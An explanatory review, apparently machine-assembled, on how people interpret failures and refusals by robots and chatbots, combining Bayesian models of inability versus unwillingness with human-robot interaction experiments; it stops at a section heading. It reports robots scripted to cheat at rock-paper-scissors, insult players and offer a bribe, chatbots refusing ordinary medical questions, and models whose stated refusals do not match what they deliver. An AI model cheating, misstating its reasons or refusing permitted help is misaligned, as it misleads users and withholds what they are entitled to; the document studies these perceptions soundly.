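# How people interpret failures and refusals of robots and AI assistants

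## What a failure or refusal leaves unexplained

Robots and AI assistants often do not do what people ask, and they seldom explain why. A home robot reaches for a cup, and its arm stops ten centimetres short. A user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it replies, "I can't help with that." In both cases the person knows what happened but has to guess the reason.

A person's guess about why a robot or chatbot failed or refused affects what they do next. When a robot doesn't pick up a cup, someone who thinks the cup is out of reach pushes it closer, while someone who thinks the robot misheard repeats the instruction more slowly. A user who decides that a chatbot's maker forbids medical answers may reword the question, switch to a rival product or complain in public. None of this helps if the chatbot has no data on the two medicines the user asked about.

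### Four possible causes

Most of these events have a cause of one of four kinds. *Inability* means that the system lacks the skill, tool, information or physical capacity to do what the person asked. *Misunderstanding* means that the system took the request for a different one. *Unwillingness* means that the system could do the task but does not, because of its own goals or judgement, or because it appears to have them. *Outside constraint* means that the system could do the task but its maker, its operator or the law forbids it. Both opening cases are open to all four. (The chatbot here runs on a *language model*, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces replies.)

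| Possible cause | The arm stops short of the cup | The chatbot replies "I can't help with that" |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The cup stands beyond the arm's reach, or the camera has lost it | The chatbot has no access to data on drug interactions |
| Misunderstanding | The speech software turned "get the cup" into "point at the cup" | The software classed a question about safety as a question about poisoning |
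| Unwillingness | The planning software weighed the risk of a spill and dropped the task | Training has left the model with a tendency to decline medical questions |
| Outside constraint | A safety limit from the manufacturer halts the arm whenever a hand comes near | The company forbids advice on medicines |

The causes can also combine. If the software misclassifies the medicine question as one about poisoning, and a company rule forbids answers about poisoning, then a misunderstanding and an outside constraint together produce the single sentence the user sees.

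A robot that can't do a task may lack the general ability to do it, or only the specific ability to do it in its current situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* illustrates the difference with a tennis player. A trained player who stands at the service line with ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. Without a racquet and miles from any court, the same player has only the general ability. Likewise, a robot arm that has lifted hundreds of cups but has a flat battery still has the general ability to lift them, and its owner should charge it and ask again. An arm too weak to lift any cup calls for a different response, though a single failure looks the same in both cases.

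The encyclopedia also describes the best-known analysis of ability, which holds that someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have criticised the analysis at length, but it gives a rough test for telling "could not" from "would not", which is whether a real attempt succeeds. Onlookers can rarely apply the test, because a robot arm at rest shows no attempt and it is unclear what would count as an attempt by a chatbot.

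### Attribution, failure and refusal

Psychologists call the cause a person assigns to an event or behaviour an *attribution*. The textbook section Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* traces the idea to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who noticed that people described moving geometric shapes as if one were chasing another. According to Macmillan's *Intentional and unintentional behavior*, people explain unintentional behaviour by causes (the ice made her slip) and intentional behaviour by reasons (she fell on purpose to make the audience laugh). The owner of the kitchen robot can give either kind of explanation. "The motor overheated" is a cause, while "It judged the cup too full to carry" is a reason and credits the robot with something like a mind.

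*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) defines a *failure* as a degraded state in which the system's behaviour departs from what is ideal, normal or correct. An *error* is a state inside the system that can lead to a failure, and a *fault* is whatever put the system into that state. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example. Too much light in a camera image (the fault) keeps the software from detecting a white glue bottle (the error), and the robot then leaves the bottle out when it reports which objects it has found (the failure). The user sees only the failure. Many writers use "error" and "failure" interchangeably, partly because it is often unclear where a breakdown began.

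Honig and Oron-Gilad count perceived failures as well as actual ones, because people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. A robot arm's planned safety stop therefore counts as a failure for a person who expected a cup. But another definition, listed in the glue-bottle article, describes failure as the robot's "inability" to function normally, which presupposes the cause.

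Failures can also be technical or social. A *technical failure*, such as dropping an object or freezing, comes from a shortcoming of the machine. A *social norm violation* breaks the expected script of an interaction, as when a robot looks away from the person it is talking to, interrupts, or repeats a question.

A finer division comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on human error. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, apply it to a robot arm whose task is to put a plastic water bottle in the trash:

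- In a *slip*, the plan is right and the execution goes wrong. The gripper does not open, so the arm pushes the bottle along instead of picking it up.
- In a *lapse*, the plan is right at first but gets lost on the way. The arm moves to the bottle, freezes for 15 seconds and goes back to its resting position.
- In a *mistake*, the plan is wrong. The arm smoothly picks up a stapler and drops that in the trash.

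The kitchen robot's stop looks most like a lapse, which shows an onlooker little. A slip at least shows the robot struggling with the right object, and a mistake shows it competently gripping the wrong one. Reason's scheme has a fourth category, the deliberate violation, which Honig and Oron-Gilad apply to users, such as someone who steers the robot into a wall on purpose. The three-way version for robots omits this category, so it doesn't cover a robot that holds back by design.

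*The pragmatic structure of refusal* (Caponetto, 2023), a philosophical analysis, treats refusal as a negative reply to an earlier speech act, such as a request or an invitation, that left the hearer free to say yes or no. The everyday word covers several acts, including declining an invitation, rejecting a request and refusing permission. Of these, only refusing permission requires authority. Anyone asked by a housemate to take out the trash can say no, but only a laptop's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can refuse to lend it. Saying no to an order falls outside the definition because orders call for compliance and don't give the hearer a choice.

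That boundary is hard to apply to machines, since people give robots and chatbots orders as readily as requests. Here a refusal is any response that declines a request or an order, openly or by implication, whatever the cause. Changing the subject can be a refusal, and so can saying "I can't help with that" when the true cause is a missing database. The stopped arm is a borderline case, because its owner may take it for a breakdown or a refusal.

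### Two meanings of "can't"

A chatbot's "I can't help with that" is ambiguous because "can" has several meanings. Merriam-Webster's definitions include being physically or mentally able to do something, knowing how to do it, having permission, being enabled by law or custom, and being permitted by conscience. Speakers can use "may" to distinguish permission from ability, but "may" is relatively rare in negative sentences, where "cannot" and "can't" usually express both. The chatbot's sentence is therefore correct English whether the system lacks the information, its maker forbids the answer, or its output presents the request as wrong.

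Requests often contain the word "can" too. "Can you get me a coffee?" is literally a question about ability, but listeners usually take it as a request for coffee, as Briggs and Scheutz note in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond*. So a reply of "no, I can't" may be an answer about ability or a refusal of the request.

When a robot says it "cannot" do something, it may be unable to do it or may be following a rule. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid robot programmed to check, before accepting an instruction, whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able, whether the moment is right, whether its social role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the act would break a norm. When an operator told the robot to walk forward at an edge, it replied that it could not because there was no support ahead.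 The operator promised to catch it and repeated the instruction, and the robot walked. It had been physically able to walk all along, and its "cannot" expressed a safety rule. The same program also gives a bare "Sorry, I cannot do that" by default when a task fails and the software has no specific reason recorded.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts language-model refusals into two basic categories, "cannot" and "should not."

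### Three separate questions

Studies of failures and refusals ask three different things, and an answer to one can easily pass for an answer to another:

1. What caused the event?
2. What does the user believe caused it?
3. What cause does the machine's own output give?

A tic-tac-toe experiment shows how the cause a person infers can differ from the true one. Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026), in *Helping or watching it happen*, filmed people playing against Epi, a humanoid robot that claimed squares by placing balls on a grid. An operator chose each of Epi's movements from a set of recordings, and the players learned about the remote control only after the games. For two-thirds of the players, the researchers built pauses of four or ten seconds into some of the moves. Epi also dropped balls and missed grasps. Epi gave no reason for its pauses, so a player who saw the arm hang in the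 air could think that the robot was considering its move, that a joint had jammed or that the software was slow, when the true cause might be an experimenter's timing schedule.

*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robotic hospital crash cart, distinguishes two kinds of errors that correspond to the first two questions. System-perspective errors start in the robot's components or algorithms. User-perspective errors are whatever the person experiences as going wrong, even when the hardware and software work correctly.

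A machine's explanation of its own behavior is also output, so it should be considered separately from what the machine does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that a language model may announce a refusal and then supply the answer, or agree to help and then not supply it. They therefore classify a reply first by what it delivers and then by the reason it gives: none, a lack of capability, the system's rules, or something wrong with the request. Sometimes a separate safety filter blocks the request, so the model gives no reply and no reasons. The stated reason also affects where the blame falls. A claim of inability places it on the model, a rule places it on an outside authority, and a moral objection places it on the person who asked.

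These questions are separate, so a finding about one may not answer another. If most users in a survey call a chatbot censored, that is evidence about their *folk theory*, their informal explanation of how the system works and why it fails. A count of replies that cite company policy is evidence about wording. Neither is evidence of what happened inside the system. Experimenters who stage a failure know its cause, but it may be one that no ordinary user would encounter. In the bottle videos that Violette and colleagues showed, a person steered the arm by remote control without the viewers' knowledge.

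### Trust, and the maker behind the machine

The guess about cause matters because trust has more than one part. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), a study of trust between people, defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations about someone's intentions or behaviour. *Competence trust* is the belief that the other party has the skills a job requires. *Integrity trust* is the belief that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable. An owner who thinks the arm is too weak has reason to doubt its competence but not its honesty. A user who thinks the chatbot has the answer but is falsely claiming it can't give it has reason to doubt its honesty instead. *Trust repair* is what an agent says or does afterwards to win trust back, such as an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Which of these is suitable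 may depend on the kind of trust at stake.

A machine's failure to act is harder to interpret than a person's. When a colleague leaves a cup on the table, an observer can assume that the colleague has wishes and ask only whether those wishes or some obstacle explain why the cup is still there. A robot may have no wishes, in which case "it didn't want to" describes nothing. Philosophers attribute abilities only to agents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the boundaries of agency are disputed and vague. A machine's maker is another possible agent. Unlike an employer, the company behind a chatbot both writes the rules and trains the tendencies that could pass for the chatbot's own judgement. Unwillingness and outside constraint are therefore hard to tell apart in a chatbot, though fairly easy to tell apart in a shop assistant. One user may conclude that the chatbot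 does not want to answer and another that the company does not want it to, and both may be describing the effect of the same training.

Researchers have studied these guesses in several ways. They have built a formal model of how an observer tells inability from unwillingness. In some experiments, robots malfunction, break social rules or cheat in front of people. In others, viewers judge videos of robots that lack ability or effort, or users receive differently worded refusals from chatbots. Experiments on *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact, test whether people regard them as lies. Interviews, diaries and logs record how people explain it when voice assistants misunderstand them at home. *Preference data*, records of which of two or more replies people chose, show how refusals fare in the votes that developers use to rank and train language models.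 Surveys and public disputes document suspicions of paternalism, censorship or political bias, and the refusals themselves show which reasons chatbots give.

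## A model of how an observer separates inability from unwillingness

An owner who watches a robot arm stop short of a cup has to infer the cause. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives an exact procedure for this. For each possible cause, the observer estimates how likely it was beforehand (its *prior* probability) and how likely the event would be if that cause were at work. Multiplying the two numbers gives the cause a score, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives its *posterior* probability, its probability after the event.

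### Reading goals and costs from behaviour

Cognitive scientists use this rule to model how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that observers expect an agent to pursue its goals by fairly efficient means. A planner goes from a goal to actions, and an observer goes the other way:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

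The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(actions | goal, environment) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way in that environment, and P(goal | environment) is the probability of the goal before any actions are observed. In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and judged which goal it was pursuing. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants judged the goal straight beyond the gap less likely, because an agent pursuing that goal would have gone through it. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a version of the model in which the agent's goal can change along the way.

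Observers can also recognise a goal that the agent never reaches. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 people animations of an agent collecting gems from behind locked doors. In one, the agent uses a key on the first door before collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the next door. Viewers identified the gem it wanted as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never get there. A model that allows for short-sighted plans and clumsy moves matched the viewers' judgments at 0.87. A model that assumes the agent plans over the whole maze and errs only in single steps shifted its estimate towards another gem that the agent could still reach.

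Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people assume from an early age that others weigh rewards against costs. Observers assume that a plan's utility is its reward minus its cost, and that an agent acts only when the utility is positive, though real decisions may follow other rules. In this model, inability is a cost too high for any reward to outweigh, and unwillingness is a reward too low to outweigh even a small cost.

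An observer therefore learns most about someone's willingness from a refusal when the task is easy. Someone who won't carry a piano upstairs may still care a great deal about helping, but someone who won't pass the salt can't care much. Children already reason this way. In one experiment, two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, and the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer.

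Children can infer inability even without seeing a failed attempt. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, children chose the one that preferred crackers.

### One failure in numbers

Suppose the owner of the robot arm thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is able to fetch a given cup and a 0.9 chance that it is willing to. Suppose also that ability and willingness are independent and that success needs both. Out of 1,000 such requests, the arm would then succeed in 720 and fail in 280. Now suppose that a willing arm makes a visible attempt, such as straining towards the cup, 90% of the time, and that an unwilling arm does so 10% of the time. The failures divide as follows.

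| | All failures | Visible attempt | No visible attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing but unable | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Able but unwilling | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Unable and unwilling | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 280 | 172 | 108 |
| Probability of inability | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Probability of unwillingness | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

The two probabilities add up to more than one because an arm can be both unable and unwilling. Before the failure, inability had a probability of 0.2 and unwillingness 0.1. The failure raises both, and whether the arm made an attempt then raises one and lowers the other.

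Finding out about one cause also changes the probability of the other. If the owner discovers a burnt-out motor, the probability of unwillingness drops from 0.36 back to its initial 0.10, because the motor alone explains the failure. If the arm turns out to work perfectly, unwillingness is certain, because the example allows no other cause.

The result depends on the assumption that only willingness affects whether the arm makes an attempt. But the robot that Briggs and Scheutz programmed checks whether it can do a task before it moves, so it may stay still because it can't do the task. If a willing but unable arm made a visible attempt only half the time, the probability of unwillingness after a failure without an attempt would be 0.50 instead of 0.83.

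### Why one failure can't settle the matter

In the example, the arm fails every time if it is unable, unwilling or both. A failure on its own therefore rules out only the possibility that the arm is both able and willing, and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other three. Asking again for the same cup under the same conditions gives the observer no new information, as long as the arm's abilities and wishes stay the same.

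When people have little background information, they explain a single episode in several ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which people wrote explanations of an agent's choice of where to eat. Some thought the agent didn't know that a shop was open, some that it wrongly believed another shop was open, and some that it preferred the place it went to. Ignorance and false belief correspond to misunderstanding in a robot, which the two-cause example leaves out. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends inverse planning to cover them, so that the observer jointly infers what an agent wants, believes and has seen.

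How an observer interprets a machine's failure depends heavily on whether they think machines can have wishes at all. The maze experiments avoided this question because the instructions described the moving dots as intelligent aliens, but a machine's owner has no such instructions. *Mental inference* treats the problem as another Bayesian inference, in which the observer compares several possible kinds of mind. It reports that people can judge an agent's mental capacities accurately from a few seconds of video. The table below keeps the arm's chance of being able at 0.8 and varies only the prior chance that it is unwilling. The other columns give the probability of unwillingness after the failure.

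| Prior chance of unwillingness | Failure alone | Failure with visible attempt | Failure without visible attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

An owner who starts at 0.01 still thinks a breakdown is more likely than a refusal after seeing that the arm doesn't move at all. An owner who starts at 0.50 is as suspicious after watching the arm strain as the owner in the middle row is after seeing only that it failed. Both have applied the rule correctly, and they disagree because they started with different beliefs about machines.

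### Cues that separate the causes

Any observation that is more likely under one cause than the other helps an observer tell inability from unwillingness. Effort helps because willing agents usually try hard. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites evidence that ten-month-old infants judge how much an agent values a goal by how steep a hill it will climb to reach it.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test by Call and colleagues that separates how a failure happens from its result. An experimenter who had been passing food to chimpanzees through a glass panel stopped, either because he was unwilling (he teased the ape with the food) or because he was unable (he clumsily dropped it). The movements were closely matched and the ape got no food either way, yet the chimpanzees behaved differently in the two cases. Human infants also respond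 differently to unwilling and unable adults when the outcomes are identical, according to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*. Engineers can design a robot's movements to show that it is trying but unable, whereas a chatbot's written refusal usually contains no comparable sign of effort.

Repeated attempts are stronger evidence of willingness than a single one. With the figures above, a second independent attempt during the same failure lowers the probability of unwillingness to below 0.01. But effort is a good sign of willingness in people partly because it is a burden to them. Running a motor a fifth time is very little burden to a robot, and the software may retry automatically, so an observer should give a machine's persistence less weight than a person's.

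Failing only on some requests can suggest either inability or unwillingness. If a robot arm has just lifted an identical cup for someone else, its owner may raise the probability that it is able from 0.80 to 0.99. If the arm then fails, the owner's probability that it is unwilling becomes 0.92. If the arm lifts light cups but fails on heavy ones, inability is a better explanation because the failures follow difficulty. Inability is a poor explanation when a chatbot answers hard chemistry questions but declines an easy one.

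Errors that benefit the agent are suspicious because accidental errors should sometimes hurt it too. If a robot keeps score in a game, random faults would favour it about half the time, while cheating would always favour it, so each self-serving error doubles the odds of cheating. An observer who initially puts the chance of cheating at 1 in 100 would put it at about 1 in 4 after five such errors in a row and 9 in 10 after ten. A bug that always adds a point to the robot's side would produce the same run of errors, which complicates experiments with cheating robots.

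The value of a stated reason as evidence depends on whether the machine would have given a different reason for a different cause. If a chatbot says "I can't help with that" whatever the cause, the sentence leaves the probabilities at 0.71 and 0.36. If it says this in 80% of failures that involve inability and 20% of the rest, the probability of inability rises to 0.91. A user who doesn't know these rates can't tell how much evidence the sentence provides.

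### Adding outside constraint

The model can also include a 0.1 chance that the maker's rules forbid the task, with a forbidden arm making a visible attempt as rarely as an unwilling one. After a failure without an attempt, unwillingness and outside constraint each have a probability of 0.48, and inability has 0.27. Further requests of the same kind can't separate unwillingness from constraint because both lead to the same behaviour, so their ratio stays the same as in the observer's prior.

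The behaviour of other agents can help an observer tell inability from unwillingness. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, model a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, while desires belong to individuals. They gave 200 people two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table instead of returning it, and Casey, an onlooker, can ask Bailey to take it back. Participants thought a tray-return norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey asked. The other story, about littering, gave the same pattern.

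A user can make similar comparisons between chatbots. If one company's chatbot declines a question that rival products answer, the law is an unlikely explanation. Comparing copies of the same chatbot is less useful because they share both trained tendencies and rules. A company that publicly corrects its chatbot for answering a question is in Casey's position, and the correction is better evidence that a rule exists.

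Tan and Ong's participants didn't treat norms and desires as fully separate, since they judged that what a person wants depends on whether the norm exists. In the littering story, the best-fitting model (correlation 0.93) had norms affecting behaviour both directly and through desires. In the tray story, that model fitted slightly worse than two simpler ones. It is therefore unsettled how people combine norms and desires, even when judging another person.

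People also draw conclusions about someone's character when they know that the situation constrained the act. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* re-examines this well-known result. Some of this tendency follows from Bayes' rule, though psychologists have often called it an error. For example, if a known safety rule stops a working arm in half of such cases and the prior probability of unwillingness is 0.10, a stop raises that probability to 0.18, because the rule might not have caused this stop. The probability would stay at 0.10 only if the rule stopped the arm every time.

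### Calculation or quick rules

People may not reason this way. They could rely on quick rules, such as "machines break" or "no means it doesn't want to", and often reach the same answers. In the maze experiments, a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards did almost as well as the full model, scoring 0.96 against 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.91 against 0.95 in the second. Dogs can tell deliberate from accidental behaviour, according to *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, even though their grasp of human goals seems to owe much to trial and error.

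*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared versions of the model with people's guesses about which door a robot was heading for. Full inverse planning matched the guesses less well as the tasks became more complex, while a version biased towards plans that are easy to predict continued to match them well.

*People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles* (Baker, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for quick rules. Participants watched a freelance worker called Teal choose between tasks, some of them paid, and rated how much Teal liked each task and cared about the job. The researchers then picked patterns of choice for which the candidate models made different predictions. Counting how often Teal chose each task matched people's ratings at 0.95, compared with 0.16 for the Bayesian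 model.

However, counting treats a paid and an unpaid task as equally liked if Teal chose them equally often, whereas participants thought that Teal liked the paid one less, since the pay explained part of the choice. The Bayesian model predicts this difference. The researchers conclude that people use mixed strategies, perhaps a fast count that they then adjust. The maze results support a similar reply to the objection. When viewers had to predict an agent's route from a new starting point, the rule about the last movement dropped to 0.54, while the best planning model reached 0.96.

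Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) pose a different challenge in *The Institutional Stance*, arguing that people understand much behaviour through roles and rules without considering individual minds. A user who thinks "that's the bank's chatbot, it isn't allowed to" may never have considered what the chatbot wants. On this view, people could consider outside constraints first, instead of adding them late in a calculation about wishes.

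The exact probabilities in the arm example are therefore a poor guide to what goes on in an owner's head. The direction in which each cue should move people is a safer thing to test, and the model makes several predictions of that kind:

1. People who see a robot try and fail should mostly infer inability. If the robot doesn't move, they should suspect unwillingness or a rule more often.
2. Errors that always favour the robot should lead more people to see intention than equally large errors that go both ways.
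3. People who doubt that machines have wishes should explain the same failure by inability more often than people who don't.
4. When a capable chatbot declines an easy request, few users should infer inability. They should disagree about whether the chatbot or its maker is responsible, and their earlier opinion of the maker should predict which side they take.
5. A stated reason should have little effect on people who think the machine would have given the same reason whatever the cause.

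## Face to face with robots that malfunction, break social rules or cheat

The observer in the model knows how often an arm makes an attempt when it is unable and when it is unwilling. Someone meeting a robot for the first time doesn't know these rates. Researchers have to infer that person's conclusions from their reactions, such as laughing, repeating an order, arguing with the robot or later calling it a cheat.

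### Errors that nobody planned

Experimenters often throw away recordings in which the robot goes wrong. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 such recordings from five studies with 137 participants. People in the videos ordered drinks from a robot bartender, assembled wooden toys with a robot, gave directions to a wheeled robot in Munich, or taught a small humanoid a task by moving it by hand. The researchers found 578 error situations. They classed 151 as technical failures and 427 as social norm violations, such as the robot asking again for directions it had already received and acknowledged.

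People talked more when the robot violated social norms than when it had a technical failure. They said more task-related sentences to the robot, such as a drinks order, and repeated them more often. During technical failures, they laughed about three times as often, looked at the experimenter twice as often and commented more to their companions. Giuliani and colleagues believe people can tell when a fault is purely technical and then stop addressing the robot.

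In one incident, a new explanation changed a man's behaviour within seconds. He had already ordered his drink and was watching the bartender robot repeatedly ask his companion for an order. He smiled, sometimes laughed, and looked back and forth between the two. Then the experimenter announced a system error. The robot went on asking, but the man stopped smiling and kept his eyes on the experimenter. The incident doesn't fit the averages, since he laughed while the robot seemed to be breaking a social rule and stopped once he knew about the fault.

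The difference in talk may also have a simpler explanation, which Giuliani and colleagues partly accept. In many of the norm violations, the robot failed to understand what someone had said, and people repeat themselves when asked again. In addition, 129 of the 201 videos show the bartender, and many participants contributed several error situations, so the 578 situations are weaker evidence than if each had come from a different person.

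Laughter is a poor guide to what someone thinks of a robot, because much of it is for other people. Participants laughed 0.22 times per error situation when they could see an experimenter and 0.01 times when they couldn't. In a companion analysis of the same videos, people gave a social signal, such as a glance, a smile or a remark, in only 49.3% of error situations. When they reacted, they took 1.64 seconds on average, and 4.39 seconds if the robot was carrying out a task that went wrong midway.

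### A faulty robot that people liked

Accidental errors differ from one another in many ways, so the same group next staged errors. In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people answered questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and then built things from Lego at its request. A hidden researcher operated the robot, which made eight errors in about twelve minutes with 21 of the participants. Four were norm violations, consisting of two 15-second silences, an interruption, and an instruction to throw three Lego blocks on the floor. The other four were technical failures, consisting of a sentence that broke off mid-word, two loops of repeated speech, and a hand that repeatedly failed to grasp what the participant held out.

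Participants liked the faulty robot more, rating it 4.30 out of 5 for likability, compared with 3.93 for the robot that made no errors. If errors made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Participants didn't rate the faulty robot as significantly less intelligent or more human-like. The researchers attribute the higher likability to the pratfall effect, a finding from social psychology that people become more attractive when they make a mistake.

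These errors had almost no consequences for the participants, however, and had little to do with how well the robot performed a task. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory. Participants enjoyed the game more when the robot made errors but rated it less competent, less reliable and less intelligent.

In the closing interviews, participants said what they had thought when the robot made a mistake. One thought the mistake was their own, another considered the errors normal for technology, and another wasn't sure whether the interaction had stopped. These remarks are closer to attributions than a likability score is, but the researchers didn't ask participants to choose between possible causes.

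Unlike in Giuliani and colleagues' study, participants spoke about equally during norm violations and technical failures, perhaps because the robot did most of the talking in this experiment. They shifted their gaze more during technical failures, whereas people in the earlier videos did so more during norm violations. It would therefore be risky for a robot to infer from people's speech or gaze which kind of error they think it has made.

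### The same behaviour in both classes

The line between technical failures and social norm violations is less clear than the counts suggest. Mirnig and colleagues classed a 15-second silence as a norm violation, while Violette and colleagues classed a robot arm's 15-second freeze as a lapse, a kind of execution error. Repetition can also count as either, since a robot that asks for the same order twice breaks a social rule, but one that says the same sentence six times in a row has a technical failure.

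The two people who coded the 2015 videos had this problem too. When a robot said it hadn't understood, the coder who took a technical view could see a speech recognition failure, while the coder who took a social view could see an acceptable request to repeat something. They eventually agreed to code everything from the participant's point of view. This suits a study of reactions, but it means the classes describe how an error looks, not what caused it.

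Giuliani and colleagues observe that norm violations often come from planning failures, which Reason calls "mistakes", while technical failures are usually slips or lapses. A robot that asks for directions twice may have lost the first answer, which is a form of inability, and one that interrupts may have mistaken a pause for the end of a sentence, which is a misunderstanding. Mirnig and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might regard every robot error as technical.

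People may also miss an error that the experimenter planned. Participants missed the 15-second silence three times during the questions and seven times during the Lego tasks, often because they were still busy with the bricks. Participants may also have missed the pauses that Stedtler and colleagues built into the moves of the tic-tac-toe robot Epi.

### Cheating at rock-paper-scissors

Cheating is harder to blame on a fault, and experimenters have used it to study when people attribute intentions to a robot. In a 2010 experiment by Short and colleagues, people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. Justin Hart, who worked on the experiment, describes its three versions in his teaching slides (*Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*). In one, the robot played fairly. In another, it declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost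 or tied. In the third, it did this and also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

Participants perceived the false announcement as a malfunction and the change of gesture as cheating. They engaged more with the robot that changed its gesture and saw more agency in it. Both versions gave the robot three undeserved wins, so the difference can't be due to how much the robot gained. A camera that misread the player's hand could lead to a false announcement. A change of gesture is harder to explain that way, because the robot seems to have registered the result and then picked the one gesture that would reverse it.

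In an experiment by Litoiu and colleagues (2015), as described in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the robot changed its gesture to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie or to turn a loss into a tie. Participants were more likely to see the robot as an agent, meaning something that makes things happen intentionally, when it cheated to win than in any other condition. This fits the model's prediction that errors in the robot's favour should look more intentional. However, turning a loss into a tie also helps the robot, and it had less effect than cheating to win.

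Litoiu and colleagues interpreted their result as evidence that humans evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation. But a robot that cheats to win also makes the player lose, which could explain the result because people tend to attribute bad outcomes to something outside themselves. Breaking any social norm might have the same effect. The norm is enough to explain why someone puts an empty container in the trash, but if the person drops it in the street, an observer looks for an explanation in that person's attitudes.

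Yasuda and colleagues tested the third possibility with 80 people, who each played 30 rounds against a NAO robot. The robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. There were four versions, with 20 people in each.

| Version | What the robot did after losing | Average share of a participant's words that fell in those two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Changed its gesture to win and claimed the round | 35% |
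| Insulting | Conceded, then told the player that they "suck at this game" | 15% |
| Cursing | Swore and conceded | 10% |
| Neutral | Announced that it needed to stretch its hand, and did so | 7% |

All three norm violations provoked more visible emotion than the stretch did. The swearing and the insults more often amused players, while cheating brought more anger, confusion and surprise. After the game, participants described the robot in writing, and two coders who didn't know which version each person had played judged whether the descriptions treated it as an agent. Only the cheating robot scored significantly above the neutral one. Participants also rated the cheating robot less fair and less honest than the robots in the other versions.

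This result does not establish that cheating is unique. In the written descriptions, the cheating robot didn't differ significantly from the cursing or insulting robot, and people attributed more agency to the robot for all three norm violations than for the stretch. With only 20 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The robot also repeated its curse or insult word for word, which may have made it sound like a recording. And only cheating made the player lose a round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the broken norm.

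Word counts are a weak measure of perceived agency, although Short and colleagues and Yasuda and colleagues both used them. A player who has just lost a round unfairly may object aloud without believing that the robot cheated on purpose. Customers also talked a lot when the robot bartender broke the social script, mainly to repeat their orders. Individual players varied widely around the averages in the table. The standard deviation for the cheating robot was 36 percentage points, about as large as the average, so some players must have said far more than others during the cheating rounds.

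Written descriptions are better evidence, but they may overstate how much intention participants saw in the robot. The coders counted "The robot rigged the game in his own favor" as a sign that the participant saw beliefs, intentions or desires in the robot. But English has few neutral ways to describe a hand that changes to the winning gesture, and someone who writes "it cheated" may be describing the event without having decided what caused it. It would help to ask participants directly whether a programming fault could explain what they saw.

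A later experiment compared a cheating robot with a cheating human and only partly reproduced the earlier results. People engaged strongly with the cheating robot and were hostile to it, but they didn't react this way to the human. If talking and protesting measured perceived agency, people should have talked and protested at least as much with the human. They may have reacted to the robot partly out of surprise that a machine would cheat.

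In another game experiment, published in 2016, a robot tried to bribe its human opponent, and only 3 of the 60 participants called the bribe a malfunction. The others didn't necessarily think the robot wanted something, as they could equally have thought that the experimenters had programmed the offer.

### A false score with money at stake

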